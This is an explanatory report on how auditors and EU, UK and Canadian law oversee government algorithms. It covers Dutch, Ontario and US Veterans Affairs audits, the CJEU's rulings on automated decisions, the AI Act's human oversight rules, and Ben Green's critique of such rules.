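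The identity office had outsourced the development and management of its passport photo algorithm under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, and did not know which characteristics the software used. If the software rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often, the office could not have found out why. The office lacked this information because of the contract, and better terms could have given it access.

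In the Enterprise Agency's system, human review guarded against wrongful rejections but not wrongful approvals. The software approved low-risk applications automatically, and businesses received the money within five days. It sent riskier applications to officials with advice about missing or contradictory information, which gave them more to work with than a score alone. Only an official could reject an application, but no official saw the ones that the software wrongly approved. The agency had also not analysed how its awards differed from what businesses had applied for, so the Court could not tell whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications.

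### What happened to the police algorithm

The Dutch police developed their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in 2014. Every week it estimated where certain crimes were likely, and local teams combined the estimates with other information to plan their work. By late 2022, 160 teams were using it for burglary and 71 for nuisance by young people.

CAS learned from past crime data. If the police had watched one neighbourhood more closely than others, they would have recorded more crime there, and the system could have kept sending them back. The auditors therefore asked whether the police checked the data and the model for bias, and found that they did not. They also found that the police had collected data on nationality without using it in the calculations. The Court concluded that the police could not rule out discrimination by CAS, though it did not find that any had occurred.

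Some of the audited organisations disputed the findings of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), which called the replies from the police and the migration directorate particularly worrying. The minister responsible for digitisation across government asked officials in each department whether it was safe to keep using the six algorithms that failed the audit while they were being repaired, and accepted their assurances.

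That June, the justice minister defended CAS in written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament. She pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and said most of the others existed but lacked proper records. She also said the crime data came mainly from reports by the public, not from what officers saw on patrol. She saw no need to switch CAS off, but asked the police to check again for bias.

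In November the minister raised another objection with the Tweede Kamer (2022), that the Court had tested CAS against general data protection law although a separate law covers police data. This may well undermine the Court's criticism that there was no privacy assessment, but it has little to do with the missing bias checks. Relying on reports from the public makes it less likely that the system's results will become its own input, but the minister conceded that those reports can be biased too.

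In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the police had quietly dropped CAS. A new justice minister confirmed this to the Tweede Kamer (2026) in March. He said that the system's exact value to police work had been unclear, that it no longer met current standards, and that fixing it was not worth the effort. He did not attribute the decision to the Court's audit. The police may have been responding to the audit when they stopped using neighbourhood statistics, such as income distribution, after 2022.

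The most telling part of his answer is that the value of CAS was unclear. The police could have tested it years earlier by giving the predictions to a randomly chosen half of the teams and comparing burglaries. The Court's framework includes questions about an algorithm's goals and performance, but as the previous minister had pointed out, the Court examined the controls around CAS and did not evaluate the system itself, so CAS might have passed with perfect documentation even if it prevented no crime.

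### The Court's survey and a later inspection

According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported using or having used 433 AI systems in total. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and had entered only 5 per cent, or about 22, in the public register of algorithms. Because the organisations described their own systems, the survey could have missed some that they overlooked or did not consider AI.

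The Court also warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. The Federal Reserve Board's list of 38 uses, all labelled "not high-impact", raises the same concern. An auditor can test such labels by reclassifying a sample of systems, but needs to know how staff use each one.

In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors, who are separate from the Court, criticised the Dutch probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess offenders' risk of reoffending, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

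### Ontario's AI scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) comes closer to testing outputs. Part of it covers AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 companies to sell them to healthcare providers. During the selection, it gave all the bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes.

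The auditors read the evaluators' comments and found that all 20 approved note-taking products had made mistakes. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two test recordings. Two recordings are too few to calculate an error rate, but the companies produced the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times, so the products may well do worse in a real clinic.

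These mistakes hardly affected the companies' chances, because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, while a presence in Ontario counted for 159. A company needed 371 points and could have scored 407 with zeros for accuracy, bias and security.

Doctors had guidelines telling them to check the notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation. The confirmation would show who was responsible for each note, but not whether the doctor had read it. Planting errors in the notes could test whether doctors were reading them.

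The audit also covered civil servants' use of AI. Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 of them visited some 400 AI websites, 244 of which a Microsoft security tool rated as unsafe. The one approved chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, accounted for 6 per cent of staff use of generative AI websites. Only 3 per cent of staff had taken the government's course on responsible use. A rule that staff must check AI output is hard to enforce when most of their generative AI use is on unapproved websites.

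The responsible ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. It reports that it has blocked high-risk AI websites and that about 23,000 people now use the approved chatbot each month. The auditors have not verified this and plan to follow up after two years. Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future purchases but agreed to set minimum scores. It promised only to examine whether the confirmation by doctors was feasible.

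### Chat tools for Veterans Affairs clinicians

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, gives its staff two general chatbots that they may use with patient information, VA GPT and Copilot Chat. To study how clinicians used them, the VA Office of Inspector General interviewed managers, read internal documents and examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another for its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). It classed 79 of the prompts as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care.

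VA was also piloting an AI scribe, which it classified as high-impact under the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum, so the memorandum's safeguards applied. It did not classify the chatbots as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work. VA's AI managers compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine points to existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may go into a patient's record. VA had in effect judged the chatbots by their general purpose, but the risk came from how clinicians used them.

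Nobody knew how much harm this had caused, if any. The inspectors searched VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI errors and VA could not identify records that AI had helped write. If a chatbot left out an allergy and the patient had a reaction, staff might report a medication error without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

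The inspectors did not measure the chatbots' accuracy either. They cited Elham Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes, which found that 1.5 per cent of sentences were invented and that 44 per cent of those, or about seven per 1,000 sentences overall, could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. VA's rate could be higher or lower, depending on the model and the prompts.

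The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in January, before the final report, of a risk to patients. VA then added its patient safety centre to a committee that assesses AI. The centre had asked in 2025 for an AI category in the reporting system but had not received a decision. VA now plans to add the category. The final report recommends that VA define what clinicians may use chatbots for, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to chatbots, and track AI errors. VA agreed to the first recommendation "in principle" and to the other two in full, with a target of April 2027 for all three.

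The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts and other evidence, and checked its output against the original material. They decided that this use was not high-impact because the output was not the principal basis for their decisions. That seems reasonable, but such a check is more likely to catch something invented than something left out, unless the inspector rereads the whole source.

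### What an auditor can and cannot reach

Most of these findings came from documents and interviews. Documents show who is responsible for a system and which checks staff recorded, but an auditor who relies on them can misjudge a system whose paperwork is better or worse than its safeguards. The Dutch justice minister argued that CAS had lost marks mostly for safeguards that the police had in place but had documented poorly. The Court was still right to insist on records, because without them it would have had to take the police's word. In Australia, the Ombudsman accepted the department's assurances about Robodebt and then published a reassuring report.

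Auditors can use logs to see what happened inside a system, such as who changed the code and when, but only if someone kept them. An auditor who wanted to check a sample of 500 AI-written notes at the VA could not draw it, because nothing distinguishes those notes from the others.

Tests and outcomes can reveal errors even when nobody can see inside the software, provided the sample is large enough. Ontario bought a facial recognition service to verify people's identities online, and one of the supplier's tests covered only 214 people. If 11 of them belonged to a minority whose members the software wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the time, the test would have had almost a one in three chance of showing no wrong rejections in that group. A test of 1,000 people from the group would show about 100 wrong rejections, which would make the problem obvious. The Auditor General found that the ministry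 had not challenged the supplier's test.

It is harder to audit how a model reaches its answers. The Court reported that algorithms are often not black boxes to auditors, but seven of the nine it examined were technically simple, and none of the four that could make decisions automatically was complex. An auditor can follow a decision tree for housing benefit from one question to the next. With a neural network, the auditor can change an input and see whether the output changes. This may expose discrimination, but it does not explain how the network reached its answer.

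Auditors also generally leave the merits of a policy to politicians. The Court of Audit checks whether the government carries out its policies economically, efficiently and effectively. It could report that a benefits office demands money from the wrong families, but parliament decides whether a family that makes a small mistake should have to repay a whole year's allowance. US law bars auditors from reviewing interest rate decisions.

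### Audit questions for machine learning

Audit offices have begun to share their methods. The INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* presented the Dutch framework to supreme audit institutions around the world, which had few guidelines of their own. Poland's audit office hosts an English version of the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, which includes the framework as an appendix.

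Several of its questions are specific to machine learning. One is whether the developers kept training and test data separate, since a model can memorise the cases it trained on. Another is whether the model uses information that becomes available only after the outcome, an error called target leakage. For example, a model for detecting benefit fraud might use the number of letters the fraud team has sent to each person. It would look very accurate on old cases, because the team writes to people it already suspects, but it would be useless for new applications.

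Auditors also ask whether the measure of performance suits the purpose. If one application in 100 is fraudulent, a model that never flags anyone is 99 per cent accurate. They ask whether the data represent the people the model will be used on, and whether anyone monitors the results after launch.

An auditor can often tell from the files that nobody ran one of these checks. Running one takes data and expertise, and the Court found that the organisations it audited did not routinely have the expertise to look for bias.

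## European law on human intervention and the right to reasons

Two EU laws give people some right to know the reasons for an automated decision about them, such as the loss of a benefit, and to get it changed if it is wrong. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers automated decisions about individuals whether or not they involve AI. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that the EU considers high-risk, though most of those duties do not apply yet.

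### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog (2023) divides the article into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest on automated processing alone, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on that person.

Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. The GDPR's introductory text, which guides interpretation, lists human intervention and an explanation among the safeguards for all three cases.

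The main difficulty with Article 22 is the word "solely". Suppose a program rejects 10,000 benefit applications a year. If the rejection letters go out automatically, Article 22 applies. If an official spends ten seconds on each case and confirms the rejection, the office can argue that a person decided and that Article 22 does not apply, which would leave the same applicants with fewer rights. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that lawyers have long worried about this word. European data protection authorities reject the argument in their guidelines, which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, but the guidelines do not bind courts.

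### When a score counts as a decision

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

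The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling turned on the score's effect in practice rather than on who formally refused the loan.

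The ruling could matter well beyond credit. Hamburg's data protection regulator related it to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. It could well cover the profiles in Poland's job centres, since clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of them. But the SCHUFA case involved two organisations, and the court reasoned partly that otherwise neither would have to explain the score. That problem does not arise when a job centre both runs the program and makes the decision, so a court could decide that the ruling does not extend to it.

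"Draws strongly" is also imprecise. A bank that refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 60 might not. An office with careful reviewers and an excellent program would also follow nearly every score, so it could come under Article 22 and need one of the three exceptions. In SCHUFA's case, the CJEU left the German court to examine whether German law provided one, according to Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

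### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled how much a person may learn about the logic of an automated decision, a question that the SCHUFA ruling had left open, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

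An expert appointed in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

The CJEU required a less technical explanation. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The organisation must give this explanation even if its system is complex. The Dutch identity office would have struggled to meet this standard for an automated decision, because it did not know what characteristics its passport photo software used.

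The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that she scored 580, that the operator requires 600, and that she would have scored 610 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for four years, she knows to contest the one-year figure.

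An explanation like this would have exposed the flaw in Robodebt. If the department had told people that it was averaging their income, anyone who had worked only half the year could have seen the error.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that Austria could not have a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. But the right to an explanation of the logic depends on the decision falling under Article 22, so an office can avoid giving an explanation by showing that a person really made the decision.

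### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act includes rules specifically about human reviewers. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A benefits office that buys a scoring program is a deployer. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as public benefits.

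The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

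Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that the program often misjudges people with irregular earnings |
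| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Read the file before agreeing to a refusal |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a risk score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Grant a benefit that the program recommends refusing |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt a batch of letters after finding an error |

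Paragraph 5 adds that when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Clause (b) is the weakest of the five. In the European experiment with recruiters and bankers, a warning about discrimination did not stop participants from adopting the AI's bias, so awareness alone may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that because the law focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider that displays a warning on the screen cannot stop a manager from giving each reviewer 200 cases a day.

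### The deployer's duties and a wider right to reasons

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose reviewers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time for review or protection for a reviewer whose override turns out badly, though a court could read time into "support". The Polish clerks lacked both, and could have had all the training and authority the article requires and still accepted nearly every profile.

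Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or rights, and tell people that they are subject to it. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so an auditor who arrives two years later may find that the logs have been deleted.

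Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the human oversight measures. But it is easier to describe a reviewer's job than to show that the reviewer catches errors. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires an office to test its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they find.

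Article 86 partly fills a gap left by the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which covers only those based "solely" on automated processing. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when an official considers the case carefully and makes the decision. The affected person can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

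AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk AI and does not apply where another EU law already grants the same right. Article 86 could help most when an applicant's case went through a real human review, because the applicant may then have no such right under the GDPR.

### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The reasons it gives are that technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For systems used in areas such as benefits, policing and employment, the dates are now:

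| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, with the doubt explained below |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for new systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for public authorities' existing systems | 2 August 2030 |

An authority that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the system's design before then. One that starts in January 2028 must comply from the first day. This gives authorities a reason to buy early and then leave the design alone, even if it needs improving.

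According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, because it is outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. If an applicant asks for an explanation before then, an office could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet. The safest course is to give the explanation anyway.

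The July regulation also weakened a duty that already applied to every deployer of AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI sufficiently. They must now "support the development" of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will still require reviewers of high-risk systems to be competent, but it does not yet apply.

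### A benefits refusal and a rate rise

Suppose an AI system scores a family as ineligible for housing benefit and an official refuses the application. The decision concerns identifiable people and has a legal effect, so whether the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply depends on whether the official really made it. If officials follow the score in almost every case, the family can cite the SCHUFA ruling and demand the kind of explanation CK was entitled to. If the official weighed the evidence independently, the family must rely on the AI Act, which covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the office will need a competent reviewer with the power to overturn the score, and the family can ask what part the score played.

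The GDPR would have applied to Robodebt, but the AI Act would not have. The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it excludes programs that follow rules written entirely by people. The US rules on high-impact AI also exclude such programs.

Suppose a central bank uses a machine-learning forecast and raises its interest rate by a quarter of a point. A household with a variable-rate mortgage of €200,000 might pay about €500 more a year. That may be a larger loss than CK suffered when refused a phone contract, but the central bank did not assess the household or use its data to make a decision about it. Article 22 protects a person from decisions "concerning him or her", while an interest rate applies to everyone. Setting interest rates is not on the AI Act's high-risk list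 either, and Article 86 gives rights only to a person "subject to a decision".

The exclusion depends on the decision, not on the institution. If the ECB used AI to shortlist job applicants, the high-risk rules would cover that system, and the EU's data protection supervisor would oversee it. The ECB's inflation model learns from data, so it probably counts as AI, and the ECB would then still have one small duty, to help the model's users understand AI.

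There are good reasons not to give every borrower a right to contest an interest rate, since millions of people could object to the same decision and the central bank could not change it for one household. Members of parliament can still use the CJEU's idea of an explanation by asking how much lower the inflation forecast would have been if wages had grown by 3 per cent instead of 4, and whether the committee would then have left rates unchanged. The central bank could answer the first question by rerunning its model, but only the committee's members could answer the second.

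### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that such rules assume people can oversee algorithms, while the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. In his view, the reviewer still reassures the public, so an agency can introduce a system it could not otherwise defend. When the system fails, the agency can blame the reviewer, although its managers chose the system and set the workload. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his conclusion that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

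Wilson and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a person played a role. A company could have reduced its liability by describing its product as having a human in the loop, without saying what that person did.

They also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, because an office does not always know which is better. The review also found that working together improved results where the AI did not outperform people. This supports Green's doubts about reviewers of good systems more than it supports doubts about all reviewers.

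Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. Article 26 requires an office to assign a competent reviewer, while Green's proposal would require it to show, for example from a trial on 1,000 past cases, that its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

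The Allegheny call screeners often caught scores that were too low, which shows that people can do this work. But their success in favourable conditions does not show that another office will do as well, so there is still reason to test each office.

A more practical objection is that reviewers can lose their skills, so proof obtained before adoption may not remain valid. The agency would need to repeat the test regularly, which Green's proposal could accommodate at some cost. Public approval also works only if the agency describes the system honestly. The Australian Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt had not been told about income averaging.

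The best defence of human intervention is that a person who contests a decision tells the reviewer where to look and often brings new evidence, as Ms D did with her payslips in Australia. Green's evidence is mainly about routine oversight, so it counts against Article 14 more than against the right to contest a decision under Article 22. But contesting helps only those who know about the decision and have the energy to fight it, and many people with Robodebt debts never saw the letter.

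The complaint about blame is partly about management rather than law. The GDPR makes the organisation responsible for complying and for being able to prove it, and it cannot transfer that duty to a junior official. It can still discipline the official or blame "human error" in a press release.

### The British and Canadian alternatives

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. If an official clicks "approve" every ten seconds, their involvement would probably not be meaningful. The British wording is clearer than the EU's, but it does not specify how much checking is meaningful.

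The same Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations therefore have less reason to claim falsely that a person made a decision, and they will also find it harder to do so.

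Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, avoids the problem of "solely". It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, whether or not they use AI. Both the Polish profiles and Robodebt's averaging would fit that description. A department answers a questionnaire about a system's likely effects, which assigns the system to one of four levels, and must publish the result. The system may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

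The directive is government policy rather than a statute, so ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. It also relies most heavily on human reviewers where mistakes do the most damage. Green would want evidence that those reviewers catch the mistakes, which a rule requiring a person to make the final decision does not provide.
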